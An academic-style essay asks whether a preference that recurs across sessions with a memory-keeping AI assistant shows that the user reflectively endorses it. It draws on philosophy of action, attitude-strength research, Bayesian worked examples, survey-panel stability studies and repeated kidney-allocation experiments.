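# Does a preference that keeps coming back show that a person endorses it? Attitude strength, stability and AI assistants that remember

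## What it is to endorse a preference and why repetition might show it

Reflective endorsement means standing behind a desire or value after considering it, not merely having it. Philosophers have worked on the idea since the early 1970s, mostly to explain what makes a choice a person's own. Psychologists have studied a related question, why some opinions last and others do not. Both lines of work bear on AI assistants with persistent memory, which store notes or summaries about a user and bring them into later sessions. When the same request keeps appearing in those records, the repetition may seem to show that the user endorses it.

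Suppose a user shows an assistant drafts of her work and, in ten sessions, asks for blunt criticism with no praise or softening. This is recurrence, the reappearance of the same request, choice or stated preference in separate sessions. She may endorse being criticised bluntly, having thought about it and decided that hard comments make her a better writer. Or she may have typed the phrase once and kept typing it out of habit. The ten requests would look the same in either case. How strongly they show endorsement depends partly on what endorsement is, and philosophers disagree about whether lasting over time is part of it, a sign of it, or irrelevant to it.

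### A desire about one's desires

The best-known account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 essay distinguished two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as the user's desire to hear what is wrong with her draft. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as her wanting to want that criticism. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, points out that Frankfurt then narrowed the idea, because someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. The user might be curious how it feels to crave harsh comments, yet have no wish to ask for any. Frankfurt required a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves her to act. He used the term "wanton" for an agent who has no second-order volitions and does not care which of her desires she acts on.

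On the 1971 account, the user endorses her request if she wants her desire for criticism, rather than her desire for reassurance, to determine what she types. Even if she wanted this in only one session, she would have fully endorsed the request in that session. Making the request ten times is therefore at most a sign that she endorses it.

Gary Watson, another philosopher of action, objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is just one more desire competing with the others, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own verdict. If it needs backing from a third-order desire, that desire needs backing too, without end. Frankfurt first responded that a decision can stop the regress. He compared this to checking a sum. A person could recalculate for ever, but once she is sure that further checks would give the same answer, it is not arbitrary to stop. On this view, an unreserved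 commitment includes the belief that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind, so stability enters the account only as the person's own prediction.

People can make decisions that they do not identify with, so in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) Frankfurt replaced the appeal to decisions with an appeal to satisfaction. The person must have a higher-order desire that supports the first-order one and must be satisfied with that higher-order desire. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) quotes the definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists in the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Satisfaction requires no further judgement or feeling of approval. A satisfied user may even know that another kind of feedback would serve her better with no added drawbacks, yet have no interest in switching. Since satisfaction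 is an absence, there is nothing for a still higher desire to approve, so the regress ends.

This makes stability more central. Someone with no inclination to change will, other things being equal, stay as she is, so we would expect her preference to keep coming back. But her satisfaction is a fact about her now, and a good argument could unsettle her tomorrow without showing that she was never satisfied.

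Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, later separated willing something freely from caring about it. In his example, a person may be quite willing to act on an idle wish to flick away a crumb, but would not mind if the wish vanished. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it. People who care treat neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they take steps to revive it when it fades. Ten identical requests for blunt comments could come from a user who would not mind losing her taste for them, or from one who would correct herself if she noticed she was fishing for compliments after a run of good reviews. Ten ordinary sessions would not show which user she is, because nothing in them put the desire at risk.

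### A policy that has to last

The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman makes duration part of endorsement itself. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the idea that human adults reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who carry projects through over time. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman defines valuing something, in the basic case, as having a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that actually moves one to act. A policy is a general intention for a type of situation. The user who wants bluntness on ten occasions values it in this sense only if she treats it as a reason in favour of a comment when she works out what to ask for, and intends to keep doing so.

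Bratman argues that a policy has a better claim than a desire to establish where a person stands. He calls this claim agential authority, and he derives it from the way policies tie what a person thinks and does today to what she thinks and does later. On the view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, such ties are much of what makes her one person over time. A review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of Bratman's papers from 2000 to 2005, explains how this answers Watson. An intention by its nature refers to the same agent at another time, the one who will carry it out, while an ordinary desire need not. A policy is therefore more than one extra desire among the others. But it can only coordinate a person's thought and action over time if it has some resistance to reconsideration and revision. Stability is therefore part of endorsement for Bratman, whereas for Frankfurt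 in 1992 it was a likely result.

Bratman describes a diner who enjoys wine but wants to work after dinner, so she has a policy of drinking one glass. Midway through the meal, with the second glass in view, she prefers two glasses to one, just this once. Bratman argues that the policy still has the stronger claim to agential authority, because the passing preference organises only the present moment. He adds that a present preference would normally override an old plan, but may not when the diner knows she would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Similarly, the user might ask the assistant for kind words on the day a rejection letter arrives without having given up on bluntness, so a preference she endorses can occasionally fail to recur.

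Bratman also worries about the opposite error, stubbornness, which is sticking to a plan against what one now takes to be conclusive reason. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he makes this point while discussing a law student who has good reason to switch from criminal law to tort law. If she switches, she still keeps her larger plan of earning the degree. Similarly, a user with a lasting policy of improving her work might ask for bluntness on early drafts and gentle line edits on late ones, and she would look fickle if we only counted her requests.

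Repeated choices don't add up to a policy either. Bratman argues that governing oneself over time takes more than a string of self-governed moments. His example is Sartre's young man, who is torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision rests on a value he really holds, but nothing connects the two. The user's ten requests could likewise be ten sincere decisions that happen to come out the same way, with no intention connecting them.

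De Mello Ribeiro, in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, objects that autonomous agency may be possible without such policies. Someone who thinks it over for a night and then asks for harsh comments for the first time in her life seems to be an example. Bratman could answer that a policy can begin in a single evening, because resistance to revision is a disposition and needs no track record. That seems right, but it also makes a track record less informative. If the stability that matters is how she would respond to pressure to reconsider, then repetition without pressure is only weak evidence of it.

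### Where the desire came from

Frankfurt and Bratman look at how a person's attitudes fit together, at a moment or across time, while John Christman looks at how she came to have them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 conditions for autonomy. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not have been influenced by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her self-reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes Christman as adding a historical component to the higher-order theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin.

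Two users might make the same ten requests for blunt comments, word for word. One came to want blunt comments after an editor's hard notes rescued a bad chapter. The other grew up with a parent who ridiculed every effort, and she has felt uneasy ever since with any response that was not harsh. Both are content with the preference now and would keep it for years. Christman's test may still distinguish them, because it depends on whether the second user would have resisted the preference had she been able to watch it form and reflect on it freely. On a historical account like this, stability alone does not show that a person endorses a preference, since indoctrination can also produce very stable desires.

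Mele notices that Christman's original conditions require rationality only in past reflection. This leaves a gap, because a person could have a desire with a sound origin and no longer be able to think straight about it. Christman agreed, in correspondence with Mele, that he wanted to require present rationality too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) places both men among those who make autonomy depend on how a person came to be as she is, and expresses doubt that this approach escapes the problems of accounts built on reflection. The best reason for the approach, also given in the entry, is that when someone has manipulated or oppressed a person, her judgements about her own desires may be just as tainted as the desires.

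Frankfurt disagrees. Aristotle held people responsible for their characters because they had partly caused them. Frankfurt replies that what counts is a person's current effort to define and manage herself, however she got there. Counting requests cannot resolve this dispute, but the dispute does affect what else one would have to ask the user. Frankfurt would need to know only how she now relates to her wish for bluntness, while Christman would also want to hear about the parent.

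### Settled without having reflected

A user who has never thought about her preference is an awkward case for anyone who relies on stability. Suppose she asked for blunt criticism in her first session because a friend phrased it that way, the answers were good enough, and she feels no pull towards anything else. She seems satisfied in Frankfurt's sense. Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person does not need to think, adopt or accept anything, which makes her look very like the wanton. Frankfurt does also require a higher-order desire, but Watson had already observed that a person can be a wanton about her higher-order desires, since she may just find herself with them.

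In "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt tries to exclude the thoughtless user by requiring that the absence of any wish to change be reflective, meaning that it must derive from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll doubts that satisfaction can both exclude this user and end the regress. If satisfaction requires nothing of her, the regress ends, but she counts as satisfied even though she has never thought about her preference. Requiring an evaluation rightly excludes her, but an evaluation is itself a stance, and one can ask whether a person is satisfied with that stance. Peeters, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, adds that resignation, depression or boredom would also leave a person with no inclination to change.

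Frankfurt seems willing to accept part of this consequence. In his 2005 text he allows that people may consent to their desires in "weary resignation", and that higher-order responses need not be especially thoughtful or even entirely overt. The chapter *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic to him than Rostbøll is. It argues that critics often miss Frankfurt's aim, which was to direct attention to avoiding passivity in how people care about things. That may be a fair account of his aim, but it does not show how an absence of restlessness by itself amounts to activity.

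Bratman's account fares partly better. It requires a policy, which is more than a lack of restlessness, so it excludes a user who repeats a phrase with no view about what should count in her deliberation. But people can pick up policies without much thought, for instance by imitation, and Bratman defends a default against reconsidering them, since minds have limited resources and it is often reasonable to leave a plan alone. Much of a policy's stability therefore comes from not thinking about it again. When a person does reconsider, Bratman keeps a presumption in favour of her old policy only so long as she does not distrust the process that formed it, which brings his account slightly closer to Christman's concern with history.

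Bratman reasonably holds that people who can step back from their motives can govern themselves without always doing so, so it would be too much to demand that she reflect in every session. The objection requires only that she has considered the desire at some point, and a run of identical requests does not establish even that. It therefore defeats the appeal to satisfaction alone and somewhat weakens the appeal to policies. Stability is not sufficient for reflective endorsement, though it is necessary for endorsement if Bratman is right. Rostbøll borrows further tests from the philosopher Richard Double, including whether a person has true beliefs about her own motives and whether she can evaluate a desire without already leaning towards it. Ten requests in a log do not show whether she meets either test.

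### What psychologists measure

Psychologists use the more modest term "attitude" for a person's overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, stress that this can be nearly anything, including a person, an object, an idea or a policy at work. They report that attitudes towards an action predict it better than attitudes towards the object it concerns. For example, liking Yosemite National Park is a poor predictor of visiting it, because distance, crowds and cost can keep people away. Similarly, our user may dislike criticism and still have a favourable attitude towards asking for it. But a favourable attitude does not amount to endorsement, because she can evaluate something favourably and wish that she did not.

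Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, define the strength of an attitude as its durability, meaning how well it lasts and resists change, and its impact on thought and action. They distinguish these features from attributes such as certainty, which often, but not always, accompany strength.

Stability, how little an attitude changes between two times, is easy to confuse with reliability, how little random error there is in measuring it. Say the user rates her liking for blunt criticism at 6 out of 7 in March, 4 in April and 6 in May. Her attitude may have dipped and recovered, which would be low stability, or it may have stayed the same while she misread the April question, which would be low reliability. We can't tell which from the three ratings alone. Requests to an assistant are also noisy measurements of an attitude. In one session she writes that she wants harsh criticism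 and in another she only asks what isn't working, so whoever counts recurrences has to decide whether both requests express the same preference. If she doesn't make the request in a session, she may have changed her mind or just been in a hurry.

A user can state the same preference in every session without holding it in between. Tormala and Rucker describe a general consensus that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them when needed, but some scholars have argued that people construct their attitudes on the spot each time. If the user constructs her preference anew in each session from the same cues (the same kind of draft, the same empty text box), she will reach the same answer without having stored a preference. But a user who cannot say why she wants bluntness may have thought it through carefully years ago, since Tormala and Rucker note that people often forget the information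 on which they formed an attitude.

### Other reasons a request comes back

Endorsement is one explanation of the ten requests. It has at least six competitors.

- She may have had a whim each time, with no connection between one occasion and the next.
- It may be a habit, a response triggered by a familiar setting, learned by repetition, that can run without a current goal. Tormala and Rucker note that habitual behaviour needs little input from attitudes.
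- She may crave the sting of criticism. Wanting, the drive to seek an experience, can come apart from liking, the pleasure taken in it, and either can come apart from endorsement, as with Frankfurt's addict who hates his addiction.
- She may be closed-minded about feedback. The preference lasts because she avoids or dismisses whatever might make her reconsider it.
- Exposure may have produced it. Repeated exposure can make people like even a nonsense word, in work by the psychologist Robert Zajonc that Tormala and Rucker describe, and someone who has read a great many blunt replies may come to like blunt replies.
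- The assistant's records may keep it going. After the first session the assistant stored a note that she prefers blunt criticism, and it has offered blunt criticism ever since. She says yes.

Whether each of these competes with endorsement depends on the account of endorsement. The user who likes bluntness only because she has met so much of it may now identify with that preference. If so, Frankfurt would count it as hers, however she acquired it. Christman would first ask whether she would have resisted the process that formed it had she noticed that process. The accounts also differ on closed-mindedness. It can produce a policy that is very resistant to revision, but Bratman would call that resistance stubbornness if it persists despite reasons that she herself recognises.

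The explanations also overlap, because many people have habits they endorse. A writer, for example, might deliberately train herself to ask for hard comments until she does it without thinking. In the comparison that follows, "habit" and "whim" refer only to habits and whims that the person does not endorse.

### What ten repetitions are worth

Probability theory has a standard way to weigh two explanations of the same evidence. Start with the prior odds, which are how much more plausible one explanation is than the other before anyone counts a single session. Then find the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

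posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Even if ten repetitions are very probable when the user endorses her request, they are not evidence that she endorses it if they are just as probable on the other explanation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an endorsed preference recurs in 90% of sessions, a whim in 30% and a habit in 80%. Each session with the request then multiplies the odds of endorsement over whim by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, and ten such sessions multiply them by 3 to the power 10, or 59,049. Someone who began by thinking whim ten times likelier than endorsement would end up thinking endorsement about 5,900 times likelier than whim. Each session multiplies the odds of endorsement over habit by only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and ten sessions multiply them by about 3.2. Someone who began by thinking habit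 four times likelier than endorsement would still think habit somewhat likelier after all ten.

The result depends on how often the rival explanation would produce the request. The table keeps the rate for endorsement at 90% and varies the rate for the rival. All the rates are invented.

| Rival's rate of recurrence | Odds for endorsement after one session | After ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the whim) | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
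| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | about 357 to 1 |
| 80% (the habit) | 1.125 to 1 | about 3.2 to 1 |
| 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.95 to 1 | about 0.58 to 1 |

If the habit recurs in 90% of sessions, repetition doesn't favor endorsement over habit, and if it recurs in more than 90%, each repetition is evidence against endorsement. A habit may well be more regular than a considered preference, because someone who has thought about their reasons will sometimes see a reason to make an exception, like the user on the day of the rejection letter.

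If endorsement, habit and whim start out equally likely, then after ten recurrences the probability of endorsement is about 76%, of habit about 24%, and of whim roughly 1 in 77,000. Five sessions in a row with the request are enough to favour endorsement over whim by more than 100 to 1, but it takes forty in a row to favour it over habit by as much. An endorsed preference fails to appear in 10% of sessions and a habit in 20%, so each miss favours habit by 2 to 1. Nine requests in ten sessions therefore leave endorsement ahead of habit by only about 1.4 to 1.

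One well-chosen session can provide stronger evidence than ten ordinary ones. If the user moves to an unfamiliar program where nothing prompts the old phrase, a habit might produce the request only 20% of the time, while an endorsed preference might still produce it 90% of the time. A request there would favour endorsement by 4.5 to 1, more than the ten earlier sessions combined. Varied behaviour can also help, for a similar reason. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1974 study in which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen measured people's attitudes towards being religious along with 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes predicted single behaviours poorly but an index of all 100 very well. If the user also joins a demanding writing group and thanks the colleague who heavily corrected her draft, a general preference for candour would explain all of it, while a habit of typing one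 phrase would explain only the requests.

The multiplication is valid only if the sessions are independent given the explanation. That is, whether she endorses bluntness or has only the habit or the whim, a request in one session must not change the chance of a request in the next. If the first session determines the other nine, as can happen when an assistant carries its notes forward, the ten requests provide no more evidence than one, and the odds against whim are 3 to 1 rather than 59,049 to 1.

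## The same survey question asked in several waves

In a survey panel, researchers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves, often two years apart. Few respondents will remember their previous answer, and no interviewer reads it back to them. Little but the person connects one answer with the next, which may not be true across ten sessions with an assistant that keeps notes. Panels are therefore a fairly clean test of how much a repeated answer is worth as evidence.

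### Fixed views and coin tosses

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same sample of Americans about government policy. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive waves, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance.

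The correlations between waves were low too. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that earlier answers didn't help predict later ones. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) gives typical values of 0.3 to 0.5 over two years. Converse found 0.24 for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Loyalty to a political party was much steadier than opinion on any policy.

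Converse doubted that people had changed their minds, mainly because answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 as accurately as answers from 1958 did. If views had been drifting, they should have changed more over four years than over two. Smith adds that the overall split of opinion hardly moved, so huge numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction and cancel each other out.

Converse proposed that some of the public held views that never changed, while the rest had no view and answered as if tossing a coin. These random answers became known as non-attitudes.

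If the proposal is right, anyone who switches sides between the first two waves must belong to the random group, so switchers' second and third answers should be uncorrelated. The people who did not switch include both those with fixed opinions and those who answered at random but happened to give the same answer twice. Converse calculated that the correlation for this mixed group should be 0.47. On the power and housing question, the correlation was 0.004 among switchers and 0.49 among the rest. Other questions fitted the prediction less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

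Suppose a survey asks 100 people the same yes-or-no question three times. Twenty hold fixed views and give the same answer each time. The other 80 toss a coin each time. Their second and third answers each match the first with probability 1/2, so a quarter of them, another 20 people, also give the same answer all three times. Half of the 40 people who answer consistently therefore have no view on the question.

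| Waves | Fixed respondents with an unbroken run | Coin-tossers with an unbroken run | Coin-tossers' share of unbroken runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | about 0.2 | under 1% |

When most people lack a view, three matching answers are poor evidence that a person has one, but ten are very good evidence that the person isn't guessing. Even ten don't show why the person keeps giving the same answer.

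There is independent evidence that people who have no attitude on a question often give a substantive answer anyway. Smith describes experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Similarly, if an assistant asks a user whether she prefers blunt or gentle comments and offers no other option, she may pick one without having a preference.

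### Vague questions

The political scientist Christopher Achen attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone who wants private housing but publicly owned power stations has a clear view, but can't report it clearly when one question covers both. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how much random error such vagueness produced in Converse's panel and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that divides the public into people with perfectly fixed answers and people with random ones.

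Converse had anticipated part of this. He argued that a question's reliability also depends on who is answering, because the same wording can work perfectly for one group and not at all for another. People who had brought up a controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. If wording were the only cause of unstable answers, theirs should have been unstable too.

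Three waves of yes-or-no answers cannot settle whether Converse or Achen is right. Suppose instead that all 100 people have a fixed view, half on each side, and that each answer has a 27.6% chance of being wrong. About 38 people would report their real view all three times and 2 would misreport it all three times, so 40 would again give the same answer in every wave. The switchers' later answers would again be unrelated, as Converse's model predicts. But on Converse's account half of those 40 have a view, while on Achen's all 40 do and 38 of them have reported it correctly.

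More waves would help distinguish the two accounts. After ten waves, the coin-toss account predicts about 20 unbroken runs in 100 and the misreporting account about 4, because even people with real views would usually slip at least once. Converse's questions also allowed more than two answers, which helps somewhat. Smith reports that Robert Erikson reanalysed the panel in 1979 and rejected the strict two-group model. It seems more believable than either extreme that, as Smith suggests, people fall on a continuum, from those who have no idea what a question refers to, through those with weak or confused leanings, to those with firm views.

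### Separating noise from change

Researchers can use three waves of answers from many people to separate low stability from low reliability, which they could not do with one user's ratings. The sociologist David Heise published the standard method in 1969.

Call the correlation between waves 1 and 2 r12, and so on. The method expresses reliability as the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. Error in either wave weakens the correlation between them, so what we observe is the stability of the underlying attitude multiplied by the reliability:

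r12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

The third line contains two stabilities because the attitude has had two intervals in which to change, but only one reliability because the comparison still involves just two measurements. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities, and dividing the third by the second leaves one stability:

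reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from 1 to 2 = r13 / r23

Suppose that the correlations between adjacent waves, r12 and r23, are both 0.45, and the correlation between the first and third waves, r13, is 0.405. Reliability is then 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.405, or 0.5, and stability from one wave to the next is 0.405 / 0.45, or 0.9. On these figures, attitudes hardly changed and half the variation in the answers was noise, even though a correlation of 0.45 makes the public look undecided.

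The method assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave, that errors in one wave are unrelated to errors in the next, and that how an attitude changes after wave 2 depends only on what it was at wave 2. If respondents remember and repeat their old answers, the second assumption fails and the question looks more reliable than it is.

The formula's results can also be interpreted in more than one way. If all three correlations were 0.24, roughly Converse's pattern for power and housing, the formula would give a reliability of 0.24 and a stability of exactly 1. Achen could read that as a whole public with unchanging attitudes answering a terrible question, while Converse could read it as a minority with unchanging attitudes and a majority with none. The formula can't distinguish between these readings because it measures only the amount of noise, which is the same in both.

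Averaging also reduces the noise. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) combined many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. They found that stability rose steadily as they added questions and could approach that of party loyalty. Such a rise is to be expected. If ten questions measure one attitude with a reliability of 0.5 each and independent errors, their average has a reliability of about 0.91. With a true stability of 0.9, the correlation between waves rises from 0.45 for a single question to about 0.82 for the average.

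This is good evidence that many people have real leanings that single questions miss. But an average shows only a general leaning. A user's requests across many kinds of task might show that she steadily favours candour, but not that she has a settled view on whether an assistant should leave out praise.

### Where the noise comes from

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that "measurement error" labels the noise without explaining it. In data from 1980, they found that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer after six months, when about 30% would have done so by chance. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer a question by averaging over whichever ones are in mind. Chance partly determines which ones those are, and recent thoughts are more likely to come to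 mind.

One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman argue that neither answer was necessarily careless or insincere. The teacher may have had both concerns all along and based each answer on a different one.

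Zaller and Feldman tested the idea in a 1987 study by asking people to talk about the issues in their own words. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues. Within a single interview, the thoughts people reported correlated with their answers at about 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the method. That fits the theory but, as they say, doesn't prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

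Suppose 70% of a user's considerations favour blunt criticism. If one consideration comes to mind at random in each session, she will give the same answer in two sessions 58% of the time. If she instead averages nine independently drawn considerations in each session, her answers will match about 82% of the time. More thought makes her more consistent, so consistency is some evidence of thought. But she could be just as consistent without more thought if the same cue in each session brought the same single consideration to mind.

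*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) challenges all these explanations. In most of its tests, people chose between two hypothetical candidates, answered several similar questions, and then answered the first question again a few moments later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer. Improving the wording of four established survey questions made no significant difference. Putting the same reminder before both versions of a question didn't either, though it should have helped if shifting considerations were the main cause. The reminder test is weaker than it looks, because a shared reminder holds only one consideration constant and the others can still vary by chance.

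They explain this by saying that people are partly random, just as two scans of the same living body always differ. In one experiment they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked for votes in four separate contests. Picking A every time is the best policy, but 45% of people didn't. Some of them may have been hedging on purpose, which would not be random. Haste also matters, since respondents who spent only two seconds on a question did no better than chance. Beyond about ten seconds, extra time stopped helping, and about 22% still changed their answer.

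These results make a missing request weaker evidence against endorsement. People also change their answers when they repeat a moral choice, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. If everyone had a fixed preference and the same error rate, a 23% rate of change would mean that about 13% of answers don't match the person's preference. Someone with that error rate would have only about a one in four chance of reporting her preference correctly ten times in a row. A perfect record can therefore mean that the question was easy (hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender) or that something other than fresh judgement kept the answer the same.

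### Settled dispositions or lasting revision

A person who changes her answer between two waves may have revised her view, or she may later return to her earlier answer. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) models both possibilities. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one and adds the effect of whatever has happened since, so changes last. In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance, so changes fade.

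If someone answers 2 on a five-point scale in the first wave and 4 in the second, the active updating model predicts another 4 in the third. The settled dispositions model predicts a 3, the average, because neither answer is a better guide to the person's baseline. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight to give the second answer when predicting the third. A weight of one half fits settled dispositions, and a weight closer to 1 is evidence that some people made lasting changes.

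They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels from 2006 to 2014 with three waves about two years apart. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of updating, and most of the others showed little. For example, between the first two waves, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer about whether abortion should be legal after rape. If every change had been temporary or a mistake, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again in the third wave. Instead, 147 did, an excess of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

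In a second study, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed each panel separately and fitted the models to all three answers instead of predicting only the last. That gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 questions. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question is a helpful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should tend to last.

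So most answers fit a model with a fixed baseline and passing disturbances better than one with lasting revision. "Settled" here means only that changes don't last. The model doesn't specify how large they are, so someone who answers by tossing a coin fits it too. Answers to some questions about race were so erratic that Kiley and Vaisey hesitated to call the views settled. Random error also looks like a passing disturbance, which biases their first test against finding updating. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, studied 544 questions from ten panels and found that long-run stability often hides a lot of short-run instability, although some people are steady on any given issue.

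Four years is also a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, examined 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits in six long-running panels from five countries. Other research had found that people change after major life transitions, and Lersch found strong support for the idea that lasting change continues throughout life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated substantially from year to year.

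These findings conflict less than they seem to. If 1% of people revised a view in each two-year interval, a four-year panel would barely detect the change, but about 18% would have revised it at least once over forty years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. It analyzed 609 questions from seven surveys and found that change within a person was common but generally small. Most attitudes would therefore last through a few months of sessions with an assistant whether or not the person endorses them, so lasting that long is weak evidence of endorsement.

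### Views formed early and never revised

Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most people have settled their views on gender, family, race and institutions by about age 18. Their models assume an existing baseline and do not include how a person came to have it.

One of the survey's questions is whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. Two women might agree in every wave that she can. The first absorbed the view from her parents and has never thought about it. The second grew up with the opposite view, argued about it for a year when her own mother went back to work, and changed her mind at 17. Both had settled on the same view before the first wave, so their answers would be equally steady. Steady answers therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 1 between an inherited view and a considered one, and asking ten more times would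 not help tell them apart.

Achen cites Lance Bennett, who argued that uninformed citizens may hold steady opinions because they know little and respond to political leaders' symbolic appeals. Party loyalty was the steadiest attitude in Converse's panel, which is consistent with Bennett's argument. Converse noted the irony that people were more constant about a party than about the policies it supposedly existed to pursue.

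Nor does lasting change prove reflection. All six of the survey's questions on gay rights showed some updating between 2006 and 2014, while leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Some people may have reconsidered the arguments and others may have followed their party. (Being asked repeatedly can shape an opinion too, though Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this explains their overall pattern.)

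What happened to people between the waves is more informative than the number of waves. Views on whether children should obey or think for themselves showed some lasting change, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may be one reason. Someone who held the same view before and after becoming a parent has at least had occasion to test it. Without such an occasion, a person may give the same answer for decades without ever considering it.

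## The same kidney-allocation choice made in several sessions

Achen blamed vague questions for unstable survey answers. A choice between two particular patients who need the same kidney is far less vague, and researchers have asked people to make such choices many times.

Software already helps match donated kidneys to patients, and it needs a rule for who comes first when two patients could use the same organ. Designers who want the rule to reflect people's moral views show them pairs of hypothetical patients, ask who should get the kidney, and train a model to predict the answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make the same choice in several sessions because, they point out, these surveys almost always ask each person only once. They imagine a doctor who puts equity ahead of efficiency one day and says the opposite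 the next, though nothing relevant has changed. A designer who asked only on the first day would build equity into the system without learning that the doctor's answer changes.

### Sixty choices a session

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited people to five sessions, on average about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons between patients. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the organ.

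Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. In two of them, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, which were the hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of these, patient A has waited nine years and has no criminal record, while B has waited seven and has two convictions. But B has four dependent children and would gain fifteen years of life, while A has two children and would gain ten years. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on, to make the pairs harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the results cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

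For each person and each repeated pair, the researchers calculated a score:

response stability = times the person chose her more frequent answer / times she saw the pair

Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks A eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 0.62 over ten answers and 0.66 over six, because one option usually gets picked more often by chance. The scores therefore overstate the consistency of people who waver a lot.

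On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when the features conflicted. If everyone departed at the same rate, two answers from the same person to the same pair would differ 11 to 32% of the time. The 23% that Jenke and King found for survey questions repeated within minutes falls inside that range. People were therefore not much more consistent on a concrete question about life and death than on survey questions, although the patients were imaginary and nobody had anything at stake.

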